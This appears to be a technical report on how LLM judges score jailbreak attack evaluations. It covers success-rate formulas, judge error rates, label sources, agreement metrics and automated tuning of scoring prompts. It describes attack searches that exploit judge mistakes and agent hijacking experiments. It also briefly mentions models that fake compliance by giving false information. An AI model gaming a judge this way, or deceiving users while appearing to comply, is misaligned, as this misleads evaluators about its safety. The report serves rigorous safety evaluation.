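# Tuning an LLM Judge's Scoring Prompt to Match Attack Success, and the Risk of Overfitting the Judge

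## What the judge does in an attack evaluation

Developers train large language models (LLMs) to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. People have found many ways around these refusals, and an input designed to do this is called a jailbreak. To measure how well a model resists jailbreaks, evaluators take a list of harmful requests, apply an attack to each one, and count how often the model helps. A second language model, called the judge, now usually reads each response and decides whether it really helps.

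An attack evaluation starts with a harmful request, which states what the attacker wants. The attack is whatever the evaluators do to the request or around it to get past a refusal. The target model is the model being tested. The judge reads the original request and the target model's response, then follows a scoring prompt to decide whether, or how far, the attack succeeded. The scoring prompt contains the evaluators' written instructions and rubric.

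An attack evaluation depends on a success criterion, which defines what counts as a successful attack, and evaluators differ on it. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, count a response as a success if the target model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if it did it badly, so code with bugs still counts. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, score a response on whether it would be useful to the attacker, so a willing but empty answer scores zero. A judge can therefore be right by one of these standards and wrong by the other. Because a judge only approximates whichever criterion is used, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, insist on keeping the two separate.

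Evaluations use a model as the judge mainly because it costs less than human labelling. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on human labellers and got 1,361 labelled responses, a bit under $2 each. Their automated judge could score a dozen attacks on their 313 requests in about 15 minutes for less than $1. Cheaper methods exist, such as searching the response for stock phrases of refusal, but they do badly because a model can decline without using any of the phrases, or ramble without helping.

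Four collections of requests come up again and again in this literature:

- AdvBench (2023) has 520 requests written by an LLM, with a fair amount of repetition (24 of them ask for instructions for making a bomb).
- HarmBench has 510 requests, 110 of them involving images, and comes with its own judge, a model fine-tuned for the job.
- StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories, chosen so that a good answer would be specific and checkable, and comes with a scoring rubric.
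- JBB-Behaviors has 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. It belongs to the benchmark that Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, set up, and it takes 18% of its harmful requests from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition.

### From verdicts to a success rate

The headline number is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the judge counts the attack as successful. Suppose there are $n$ requests $q_1, \dots, q_n$, the target model gives response $r_i$ to the attacked version of $q_i$, and the judge assigns the pair a score $s(q_i, r_i)$. Then

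$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[s(q_i, r_i) > t\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the score is above the threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. If the judge only answers yes or no, the score is already 1 or 0 and the threshold does no work.

With a graded score, such as 1 to 10, someone has to pick $t$, and the choice can be fairly arbitrary. The StrongREJECT rubric is a good example. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal, rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5, rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and combines them:

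$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A non-refusal rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness gets $(0.5 + 0.75)/2 = 0.625$. The rubric has no cut-off for deciding whether that score counts as a successful attack. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, set their own cut-off of 0.5 so that they could report success rates. With a cut-off of 0.7, the same response would have counted as a failure.

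The number of attempts matters even more. Many evaluations try each request several times and call it broken if any attempt works. With $N$ responses $r_{i1}, \dots, r_{iN}$ per request, the formula becomes

$$\text{ASR}_N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j \le N} \mathbf{1}\big[s(q_i, r_{ij}) > t\big]$$

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this any-of-$N$ rule as standard practice, but HarmBench's formula averages the verdicts over all the attempts at a request. If exactly one of the ten attempts at each request succeeds, averaging gives an ASR of 10% and the any-of-ten rule gives 100%.

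For a request that succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $N$ is $1 - (1-p)^N$, which climbs quickly. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and its rival 31%. The evaluators had drawn 392 responses per request for the attack with the higher figure and a single response for the other. With 392 tries, even a request that gives way 1% of the time will give way at least once with probability 98%. They also tried using no attack at all. Drawing 50 responses to each of 160 unaltered requests, they got an any-of-50 success rate of 83% on Llama 2 7B Chat, a model for which an earlier study had reported 31% from one response per request. (The judges were not identical, so the gap is only indicative.)

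The any-of-$N$ rule is reasonable in itself, because a real attacker can often try again, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends testing for that. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments in which staff tried to divert an AI agent, running on a 2024 model, into five kinds of malicious task. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25. If every task had the same 57% chance each time, 25 attempts would have succeeded on practically all of them, so the chances must have varied a great deal from case to case. One therefore can't work out an any-of-25 rate from an average one-attempt rate, and a reported ASR means little without $N$.

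### Guiding the search and reporting the result

In many evaluations, the judge scores responses during the attack as well as after it. Automated attacks are often searches in which a program generates a batch of attempts, the target model responds, a judge scores the responses, and the program develops the best-scoring attempts further. The guiding judge is the one whose scores determine which attempts are developed further, and the reporting judge is the one whose verdicts produce the published success rate. It is convenient to use one model with one scoring prompt for both.

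Chao and colleagues forbid people to use their benchmark's judge to develop the attacks or defences they submit, so that submissions don't overfit to the judge. They also reserve the right to check submissions by hand and flag those with many false positives, which suggests they did not expect the rule to be enough.

Using one model to pick responses and another to judge them is only a partial separation if the two models are alike. In the 392-response evaluation above, a separate scoring model picked the best response for each request, and the reporting judge judged only that response. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran a version of the experiment with the reporting judge also picking the responses, the success rate rose only modestly. This is weak evidence that one model can safely do both jobs, because the evaluators had trained the two models in the same way on data from the same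 distribution, and the models probably shared most of their mistakes.

The two jobs also call for different kinds of output. A yes-or-no verdict is enough for reporting, but it is a poor signal for guiding a search because nearly every early attempt fails. A flat refusal and a response that goes halfway towards answering both get a 0, so the scores don't show which is the better starting point. The score changes only when an attempt succeeds outright, and under an any-of-$N$ rule the search on that request is then over. A graded score is more useful for search because it ranks a partial answer above a refusal.

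*Align to Misalign* (Koo, Kim and Kim, 2026) starts from this usual argument for graded scores and presents AMIS, a method that tunes the attack and the scoring prompt together. Its comparison of scoring prompts gives the argument mixed support. Searches guided by a yes-or-no score succeeded on 80% of 50 requests, compared with 86% for a 1-to-10 scale and 68% for a 0-to-5 scale. The 1-to-10 scale's lead over yes-or-no therefore comes to three requests.

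I read this as a sign that a finer scale is not much use unless the scores on it track success.

A judge can give the same vague, partly compliant answer a 3 under one scoring prompt and a 7 under another, even if both prompts use a 1-to-10 scale, so evaluators may tune the prompt. They collect responses with success labels, which are yes-or-no verdicts from a program, a person or another model, and rewrite the prompt until the judge gives high scores to the labeled successes and low scores to the labeled failures.

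### What a judge gets wrong

Suppose an attack produces 100 responses, and careful human readers find that 20 of them are real successes. A judge scores the same 100 responses:

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Real failure | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successful, here 19 of 20, or 95%. Specificity is the share of real failures that it counts as failed, here 70 of 80, or 87.5%. The other 10 failed attacks, which it counts as successful, are false successes, usually called false positives in statistics. Precision is the share of its "success" verdicts that are right, here 19 of 29, or about 66%.

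The judge's labels match the human readers' on 89 of 100 responses, but they give an ASR of 29% when the true figure is 20%. About a third of the responses it labels as successes are failures. Failures outnumber successes four to one, so even a modest error rate on failures produces many false successes.

These numbers are invented but plausible. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 300 examples. They adopted Llama-3-70B with a custom scoring prompt, which agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, with a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 88.4%. A rule that looked for refusal phrases had nearly the same sensitivity, 90.9%, but a specificity of only 35.8%. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time, so the human labels are not perfect either.

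Chouldechova and colleagues put the relation between the true and the reported rate into a formula. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, and each request gets one response, the rate that the judge will report on average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{sensitivity} \times \alpha + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \alpha)$$

For the table this gives $0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.125 \times 0.8 = 0.29$. If the same judge scores a much weaker attack, where only 4 responses in 100 are real successes, the expected reported success rate is $0.95 \times 0.04 + 0.125 \times 0.96$, or about 16%. That is four times the true rate, and precision drops to 24%. Precision therefore depends on how often the attack really works as well as on the judge, so a judge that looks trustworthy on a strong attack may be close to useless on a weak one.

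### One number, two explanations

Tuning a scoring prompt can overfit it to the labelled examples, so that it picks up their accidental features and does well on them but worse on new cases. For example, if most of the successes in the labelled set happen to be long, the tuned prompt may reward length. It would then match those labels well but score new responses too highly when they are long and useless.

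Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A judge's score may track real success well enough across ordinary responses, but a search for high scores will also find responses that score high because of the judge's mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues gave a similar warning about attack evaluations in 2024. They found that several earlier works had optimised their attacks on the same metric they used to report results. They said this can lead to "substantial gaming" and called for held-out judges and for separate validation and test requests.

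Suppose the scoring prompt and the attack both change, and the reported success rate rises from 29% to 39%. The attack may have improved, since about 32 real successes in 100 would produce that figure with the judge in the table. Or the judge may have become laxer. If the new scoring prompt lowers specificity from 87.5% to 75% and leaves sensitivity unchanged, the original 20 real successes and 80 failures yield 19 true positives and 20 false positives, which is also 39%. Freezing the scoring prompt does not remove this ambiguity, because a search can drift towards the kinds of failed response that the judge already accepts, which also lowers specificity.

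Davis and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They kept a plain yes-or-no scoring prompt fixed and changed only the judge model, and the reported success rate of one attack went from 6% to 88%. But they also used the same model as the guiding judge inside the attack, so each figure comes from a separate run of the search. The 82-point gap may partly reflect differences in how well the attacks worked and partly differences in how strict the judges were, and we can't determine how much each contributed from the success rates alone.

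## Choosing the success labels and the agreement score

To tune a scoring prompt, evaluators need responses with success labels and an agreement score, a single number that measures how well the judge's scores match those labels. The tuner then optimises only that number. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) found that unconstrained prompt optimisers dropped required clauses from a prompt when that raised the metric. Mistakes in the labels and quirks in the agreement score are therefore likely to affect the tuned judge's scores.

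### Where the labels come from

When a program can check an attack's outcome, it is the best source of labels. If an attack tries to make an AI agent email a file to an outsider, a script can check the agent's outbox afterwards at almost no cost, and it will give the same answer every time. But the script will miss successes the programmer didn't anticipate, such as the agent uploading the file instead of emailing it. Tuning the scoring prompt to those labels will make the judge count uploads as failures too.

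Most jailbreak tests produce only text, so there is no outbox to check for evidence of success. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a workaround by Nikolić and colleagues (2025), who measured how much accuracy a model loses under attack on harmless questions with known answers. The loss reached 92% on mathematics. This measurement is useful for assessing an attack, but it can't be used to label individual responses to harmful requests. Pattern-matching programs, such as those that search for refusal phrases, can label these responses, but *AlcaTRAz* (2026) rates them as highly unreliable.

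Human raters can judge a response by its meaning. *AlcaTRAz* says manual labelling is often the most faithful method, but that studies usually rely on one annotator or very few. Cost is the obvious reason. *JailbreakEval* (2024) mentions a study that paid its annotators $27.50 an hour, and ranks human annotation only third among the methods in use. Using several raters per response is better than using one, because their errors partly cancel out. Souly and colleagues took the median label of five people.

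Careful human labels still contain mistakes. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found some when they checked their own labels for *AI Security Leaderboard*. Five members of the red team (people who attack systems in order to test them) at FAR.AI, a research organisation, labelled 600 responses after practising on ten shared examples and refining their instructions. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample, and their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.80.

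The team then compared the human labels with their automated judge's verdicts and found 84 disagreements. Reviewers reread those 84 responses without seeing the first label or the judge's verdict, and overturned 18 of the human labels. The first labellers had counted five successes among 100 responses from GPT-5.5. The reviewers overturned all five, so the human-labelled success rate on that model fell from 5% to zero.

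This second reading covered only the responses on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, so it could raise the judge's agreement with the humans but not lower it. Agreement rose from 86% to 89%. If the judge and the first labeller had made the same mistake on a response, nobody checked it again.

A model's verdict is far cheaper. According to Wu and colleagues, the StrongREJECT rubric takes one model call per response. Their much more elaborate judge, SEAV, splits a response into steps and checks each step with a web search. This takes about eight model calls and five searches per response and costs about 20 cents. Models can also refuse to grade harmful text, so *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) ran the scoring prompts on a judge model without the usual refusals.

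For AMIS, Koo and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to read each request and response and answer yes or no to whether the attack succeeded. They treat these answers as the ground truth. The same model gives graded scores using a different prompt, which AMIS tunes so that the scores match the yes-or-no answers.

A judge tuned to match a model's verdicts learns that model's mistakes. In the earlier table of 100 responses, the judge missed one real success and counted 10 failures as successes. If that judge supplies the labels, a scoring prompt that copies all of its verdicts will have perfect agreement but give an ASR of 29%, when the true figure is 20%. A scoring prompt that gets all 100 responses right will agree with only 89 of the labels, so the tuner will discard it and keep the first one.

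Mistakes on this scale are realistic. Mu tested six judges on 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, of which humans had labelled 73 as successes. The JailbreakBench scoring prompt was right on 85.5% of them, but its precision was only 64.7%, which works out to 55 correct "success" verdicts and 30 false ones. Mu ran the prompt on a different model from the one Chao and colleagues had chosen, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of their judge. The best of the six, JADES, had about 10 false successes. It breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

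Models also differ in which mistakes they make. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, had three leading models grade the same answers to medical cases with the same rubric. On one set of cases, physicians and Gemini each gave an average of 74% of the available marks, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. But on a set of emergency-room cases, Claude was the most lenient of the three models. If a model's severity varies in the same way when it grades attack responses, evaluators who take labels from one model can't correct for its severity with a fixed adjustment.

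### Willingness to comply and usable content

Raters will also disagree if they are answering different questions. If a response agrees to help and confidently lays out detailed steps that would not work, a rater labelling willingness to comply will correctly mark it as a success, while a rater labelling usable harmful content will correctly mark it as a failure.

In the JailbreakQR dataset, about a third of the responses have a yes-or-no label that depends on the criterion for success. Three raters sorted each of the 400 responses into failed, partially successful and successful. To get yes-or-no labels, Mu counted the partial successes as successes, while Wu and colleagues dropped them, leaving 262 responses.

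JADES came first of six judges in Mu's test on this dataset, with 92.3% accuracy, and last of six in the test by Wu and colleagues, with 81.3%. The two tests also used different judge models and compared JADES with partly different sets of judges, so the treatment of partial successes may explain only some of the gap. Evaluators who read only one of these papers would think the ranking is more settled than it is.

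"Usable" needs a definition too. Timm and colleagues told their raters to ignore how a response opens, so a refusal followed by specific, actionable guidance counts as a success. Responses that open cheerfully but contain nothing harmful don't count, nor do responses that help with a different harmful task. For technical requests, the response must commit to enough detail for an expert to check, but the raters weren't experts in those subjects and didn't check whether the details were right.

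SEAV does check whether an answer is correct. Wu and colleagues applied it to step-by-step responses that earlier datasets had labelled as successes, and it rejected 26 of 51 from JailbreakBench, 15 of 68 from GPTFuzz and 17 of 49 from WildGuardMix. It accepted all 77 from JailbreakQR. No human settled these disagreements, so the rejections mix real differences in criteria with SEAV's own errors. A spot check also found that SEAV sometimes passed instructions too vague to follow. The FAR.AI raters can therefore count a detailed but wrong answer as a success when SEAV rejects it, and SEAV can pass a correct but vague answer that the raters would reject.

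The same paper includes a harder test of 154 responses in which models faked compliance by deliberately giving false information. The StrongREJECT rubric, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is but not whether it is true, counted 95.5% of them as successes. SEAV counted 42.2%. Wu and colleagues did not verify that every response was in fact wrong, so neither figure is an exact error rate.

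Usable content is not the right criterion for every request. Wu and colleagues accept that a model should refuse outright to produce some material, such as sexual abuse of children or synthesis routes for biological and chemical weapons, and that evaluators can count anything short of outright refusal as a successful attack. A labelled set may therefore need different criteria for different categories, and the scoring prompt has to state which one applies.

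Evaluators can also run a small study before labelling starts to find out what their raters respond to. In *Speak Easy* (2025), GPT-4 turns each of 10 harmful responses into 16 variants with different combinations of four attributes, including actionability (clear steps that someone could carry out) and coherence. Human annotators then rate each variant for the four attributes and for overall harm. A similar study would show whether two raters mean the same thing by "harmful".

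### The AMIS alignment score

Once the labels exist, the tuner needs a way to compare them with graded scores. For a response with score $s$, Koo and colleagues use

$$\text{alignment} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{|s - s^*|}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}\right)$$

where $s^*$ is the bottom of the scale if the label is a failure and the top if it is a success. On a 1-to-10 scale the range is 9. A failure scored 1 earns 100, a failure scored 5.5 earns 50, and a failure scored 10 earns nothing. A success scored 8 earns 77.8. (A diagram in the paper gives 78 for a success scored 7, but the formula gives 66.7.) The alignment of a scoring prompt is the average over the logged responses. A language model then reads the earlier scoring prompts with their averages and writes a new one that it expects to do better.

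The formula is easy to compute and gives partial credit, but it has two weaknesses. This report's analysis of them does not come from the paper.

The first concerns uncertainty. Suppose the judge can't tell certain responses apart, so it gives them all the same score, and a share $p$ of them are successes. Write $u = (s-1)/9$ for how far up the scale the score lies. The expected alignment is

$$100\,\big[\,p\,u + (1-p)(1-u)\,\big] = 100\,\big[(1-p) + (2p-1)\,u\,\big]$$

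This is linear in $u$, so the best score is always at one end of the scale, 10 if $p$ is above a half and 1 if it is below. At exactly a half, every score gives an average agreement of 50. With $p = 0.8$, a calibrated judge would go 80% of the way up the scale and give 8.2. It gets 80 on the successes and 20 on the failures, for an average of 68. A judge that gives 10 instead gets 100 on the successes and 0 on the failures, for an average of 80.

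The scoring prompt with the highest possible alignment is therefore a yes-or-no judge that gives only scores of 1 and 10. AMIS uses graded scores because yes-or-no verdicts guide a search poorly, so perfect alignment would remove the gradation that Koo and colleagues wanted. Their tuner did not produce such a judge, as the optimised scoring prompt they print still describes four bands of harmfulness. A few rounds of rewriting may be too few to push scores much towards the extremes. A longer run or a better optimiser would be more likely to do so.

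The second weakness appears when the labels are imbalanced. If 90% of the logged attempts fail, a judge that always answers 1 gets 100 on nine responses out of ten and 0 on the tenth, so its alignment is 90. A judge that gives every failure a 3 and every success an 8 separates the two perfectly, but it gets 77.8 on every response, so its alignment is about 12 points lower.

Imbalance also makes alignment hard to compare between rounds, because AMIS measures each scoring prompt on the log of the search it guided. Suppose a judge's alignment averages 90 on failures and 60 on successes. If the attack improves and the share of successes rises from 10% to 50%, the judge's overall alignment drops from 87 to 75, even though it is no worse on either class. Koo and colleagues plot the two classes separately, which is the right way to spot this, but the tuner uses the combined average.

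Buckley and colleagues saw this kind of collapse when fine-tuning a model to grade medical answers as physicians do. They normally balanced the training data so that common scores didn't swamp rare ones. When they skipped that step, accuracy stayed about the same, but a version of kappa that penalises large misses more heavily fell from 0.72 to 0.51. The model had drifted towards the most common scores. Prompt tuning differs from fine-tuning, but a prompt tuner that rewards average agreement risks causing the same drift.

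### Other agreement scores, on ten responses

A toy dataset of ten responses, two successes and eight failures, makes the alternatives easier to compare. Three judges score each response from 1 to 10. The constant judge always gives a 1. The strict judge gives only 1s and 10s, and misses one of the successes. The graded judge uses the whole scale and scores both successes above every failure, but it scores some of the failures too high. For measures that require a yes or no, any score above 5.5 counts as a success.

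| | Constant judge | Strict judge | Graded judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on the 2 successes | 1, 1 | 10, 1 | 10, 8 |
| Scores on the 8 failures | all 1 | all 1 | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 |
| AMIS alignment | 80.0 | 90.0 | 72.2 |
| Class-balanced alignment | 50.0 | 75.0 | 78.5 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
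| False-success rate (lower is better) | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 50% | 100% |

AMIS alignment puts the graded judge last, behind a judge that never reads the response.

**Class-balanced alignment** averages the successes and the failures separately, then averages the two results. This removes the reward for always answering 1, but it still favors extreme scores because expected alignment is linear in the judge's score. The best answer now switches from 1 to 10 at the overall success rate, here 20%, instead of at a 50% chance of success. A kind of response that succeeds 30% of the time should therefore get a 10, so calibration hardly improves.

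**The Brier score** rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 and averages the squared distance from the label. Squaring fixes the first weakness. When 80% of a kind of response are successes, a calibrated score of 8.2 has an expected Brier score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.20 for a flat 10. On an unbalanced log, a judge that always answers 1 can still get a good Brier score, such as 0.10 if 90% of attempts fail. Comparing each judge with the best constant score reveals this problem. In the toy dataset, the best constant is 2.8, with a Brier score of 0.16. The strict and graded judges beat that, but the constant judge does not.

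**Cohen's kappa** compares the judge's agreement with the labels to the agreement expected by chance. The strict judge agrees with the labels on 9 responses out of 10. It calls 10% of responses successes and the labels call 20% successes, so chance would give agreement of $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.74$. Kappa is $(0.90 - 0.74)/(1 - 0.74)$, or 0.62. In Mu's test, the JailbreakBench prompt was 85.5% accurate, while calling every response a failure would have been 77.9% accurate. The prompt's kappa is about 0.60.

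Kappa depends on the cut-off as well as on the scores. With a cut-off of 7.5 instead of 5.5, the graded judge would classify all ten responses correctly, and its kappa would rise from 0.55 to 1. Trying a few cut-offs before rewriting the prompt is worthwhile, but evaluators should then test the chosen one on fresh responses.

**Rank correlation** depends only on the order of the scores, not on the cut-off. The table uses the rank-biserial correlation, a version that suits yes-or-no labels. It pairs every success with every failure, which gives 16 pairs here. Each pair counts as 1 if the success has the higher score, −1 if it has the lower score and 0 if they tie, and the correlation is the average over all pairs. The graded judge scores the success higher in all 16 pairs, so its correlation is 1. The strict judge does so in 8 pairs and ties in the other 8, so its correlation is 0.5.

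**The false-success rate** is one minus specificity. The graded judge counts two of the eight failures as successes. The constant judge never makes this mistake because it labels every attack a failure, so the rate is informative only alongside sensitivity.

### Matching the score to the judge's job

A guiding judge has to pick out the best attempts at a given request, so rank correlation is the natural choice. It must be computed within each request because some requests are easier to break than others, and a judge can get a good correlation over the whole log by recognising the easy ones. That doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same request.

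*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this gap on ordinary chat responses. GPT-5 scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer it scored highest captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given over a random pick.

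Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 of the available values and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. When the judge was asked to compare two answers directly, the share of the possible improvement that it captured rose from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs, although 500 of those pairs were easy controls that inflate the figures. Evaluators who tune a guiding judge should therefore check its tie rate as well as its rank correlation. Landesberg's figures may not carry over to an attack search, because they come from a single round of selection and an attack search selects repeatedly.

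The Brier score is a reasonable second measure for a guiding judge, especially if the judge's scores also decide which requests get more attempts. Neither the Brier score nor rank correlation helps early in a search, when every attempt fails. Rank correlation with yes-or-no labels ignores pairs of failures, and the Brier score is best when the judge gives every recognisable failure a 1, however close it came to succeeding. To tune a judge to score more promising failures higher, evaluators need labels that distinguish them, such as the three levels in JailbreakQR or human comparisons between pairs of responses.

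A reporting judge, by contrast, only needs its verdicts to add up to the right success rate. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be appropriate for comparing models across many prompts. A report of an ASR should include the judge's false-success rate and sensitivity, because these and the true success rate determine the ASR the judge will report on average. Kappa is useful when the tuner needs a single number to choose between scoring prompts, but it doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes.

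The more rarely an attack works, the lower the judge's false-success rate needs to be. The automated judge that Timm and colleagues used had a false-success rate of 2.3% on the 600 responses, after the second reading, and missed 23.6% of the real successes. These rates suggest that it will mostly understate an attack's success, but it can still overstate an attack that rarely works. The 600 included 200 randomly chosen responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two most robust models in the sample. None was a real success, but the judge flagged two, so every "success" verdict on these models was wrong.

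## Rewriting the scoring prompt automatically

With labelled responses and an agreement score in hand, evaluators can leave the rewriting to a program. Most methods follow the same loop:

1. Start from a seed prompt, usually one that a person wrote.
2. Run the judge with that prompt on some labelled cases and compute the agreement score.
3. Give another language model, the rewriting model, information about the results and ask it for a new scoring prompt.
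4. Score the new prompt on labelled cases and keep it if it does well enough.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then freeze the best prompt and use it unchanged on new responses.

Automatic rewriting changes only the scoring prompt and leaves the judge's weights fixed. Careful evaluators divide the labelled cases into three sets. They give the rewriting model the tuning set to learn from, select the candidate prompt that scores highest on the validation set, and measure that prompt once on the test set. The selected prompt's validation score is biased upwards because the prompt was chosen for having the highest score.

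### What the rewriting model reads

The methods differ most in step 3. Those that provide the least information give the rewriting model only earlier prompts and their average scores, which is how AMIS tunes its scoring prompt. These scores can show that longer or stricter prompts did better, but not which mistakes the rewrite should fix.

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) is a general prompt optimiser from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) that shows the rewriting model the current prompt's mistakes. To tune a judge, it runs the current prompt on a small random batch of tuning cases. The rewriting model then reads the prompt, the judge's inputs, reasoning and outputs, the scores, and any written feedback, which can include a human rater's explanation of a label. In a step called reflection, it describes what went wrong and proposes new instructions. GEPA reruns the new prompt on the same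 batch and discards it unless the average score improves, so only rewrites that pass this check get a full validation run.

To choose which prompt to rewrite, GEPA first finds the prompts that score highest on each validation case. It drops any prompt that another matches or beats on every case, then picks at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on more cases. A scoring prompt that is right on 18 of 26 cases can therefore survive alongside one that is right on 20, if it is right on a case the other gets wrong. This keeps the search from getting stuck on one prompt that further rewriting doesn't improve. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average.

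Some patterns in a judge's mistakes only show up in aggregate, so a rewriting model that sees just a handful of mistakes can miss them. *SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a system from LinkedIn, lets the rewriting model write and run Python code on a table of the judge's results. The model also chooses when to score, analyse, rewrite or stop. One of LinkedIn's judges had to sort cases into five categories, and with the seed prompt it lumped most of the rare categories in with the most common one. The rewriting model tabulated which categories the judge confused, then rewrote the definitions of the worst pair. Repeating this raised kappa from 0.20 to 0.98 in the best of five runs, and the worst run reached 0.86.

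Removing the Python tool lowered kappa on this judge by about 0.79 in a single-run comparison. When two ready-made analysis tools replaced it, kappa was only 0.23, even though one of them produced the same kind of confusion table. The benefit apparently comes from letting the model choose its own analysis. A yes-or-no attack judge has only two categories to confuse, so the equivalent analysis would group its errors by type of request or by some feature of the response.

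SPLICE restricts what the rewriting model can change. Acharya and colleagues divide the prompt into blocks, such as the role, the criteria and the output format, and mark each one as editable or frozen. A critique model notes what worked and what failed in each editable block, so a rewrite is less likely to discard good instructions. The rewriting model also receives the last five critiques and how much the best score rose after each.

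SPLICE keeps several prompts at once and can reserve places for prompts with a different parent. On one reasoning benchmark, a search without a reserved place stayed near 21% accuracy for 13 rounds, while every version with a reserved place passed 92% by round four. The effect was much weaker elsewhere.

SPLICE also scores each prompt on the validation set once and keeps that score, so the best recorded score can never fall. Rescoring on fresh cases would avoid rewarding a lucky first result, but it takes a lot of labels. Suppose the search keeps $W$ prompts and writes $k$ rewrites of each. To hold the chance of losing more than $\varepsilon$ of true accuracy in one round below $\delta$, Acharya and colleagues' bound asks for

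$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{W(1+k)}{\delta}$$

fresh cases for each prompt in every round, when each prompt gets its own independent batch. With four prompts, three rewrites of each, and a 5% chance of losing more than 20 percentage points, that is 145 labelled cases per prompt, or 2,320 a round for all 16 prompts. If all the prompts share one batch, the bound doubles to 289 cases, but that covers the whole round. Several of the judge-tuning studies below had fewer than 289 labelled cases in total.

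The last approach keeps the instructions unchanged and adds labelled examples to the prompt. DSPy, a programming framework for language models, includes an optimiser called LabeledFewShot that does this without using a model to rewrite the prompt. Another DSPy optimiser, SIMBA, adds either a new rule or a new example at each step.

### RubricForge on agent tasks

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, applied GEPA to a judge whose labels come from a program. In their method, RubricForge, the judge reads transcripts of an AI agent doing ordinary customer-service or shopping tasks, not attacks, and decides whether the agent succeeded. Because the labels don't depend on anyone's opinion, this is a cleaner test of the tuning than most jailbreak data would allow.

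The main benchmark is τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from retail and airline customers. A program compares the final database with the correct one. The judge reads the agent's actions, the tools' outputs, the customer's replies and the final answer, but not the result of that comparison. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, serves as both agent and judge.

Quinn and colleagues split 173 transcripts into 85 for tuning, 26 for validation and 62 for testing, and kept all transcripts of the same task in the same set. Successes were rare, with 12, 4 and 10 in the three sets.

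The seed prompt was a generic rubric in the style of G-Eval, a widely used method of grading text against written criteria. In each round, the judge scored four tuning transcripts. The rewriting model then read the rubric and the transcripts the judge had misjudged, along with their true labels, and wrote a revised rubric. The search used 208 judge calls. Scoring six prompts on 26 validation cases accounts for 156 of them and leaves 52 for the four-transcript batches, so the search could have tried only a few rewrites.

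The seed prompt was right on 17 of the 26 validation cases. The five rewrites that entered the pool were right on 19, 19, 18, 20 and 18. Quinn and colleagues froze the one that got 20, which raised validation agreement from 0.654 to 0.769. That prompt lists five criteria: authentication, checking the order, fulfilling the request, error-free tool use and clear communication.

The results on the 62 test transcripts are below. A false pass is a failed task that the judge counts as a success, so it corresponds to a false success in an attack evaluation.

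| | Seed prompt | Tuned prompt | Seed prompt plus 4 examples | Always "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes caught, of 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| False passes, of 52 failures | 9 | 6 | 17 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.774 | 0.613 | 0.839 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Success rate reported (true rate 16.1%) | 17.7% | 12.9% | 32.3% | 0% |

The gain in accuracy comes from three transcripts that the tuned prompt got right and the other judge got wrong. McNemar's test compares two judges using only the cases where exactly one is right, and these three were the only ones. If each were a coin flip, a split this lopsided would occur a quarter of the time, and Quinn and colleagues report p = 0.248. They interpret this as a real near-tie rather than a shortage of data, because the same test did find a significant difference between the tuned prompt and two worse judges. I don't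 think that follows. No result could have been significant with only three disagreements, because getting below 0.05 takes at least six, all in the same direction.

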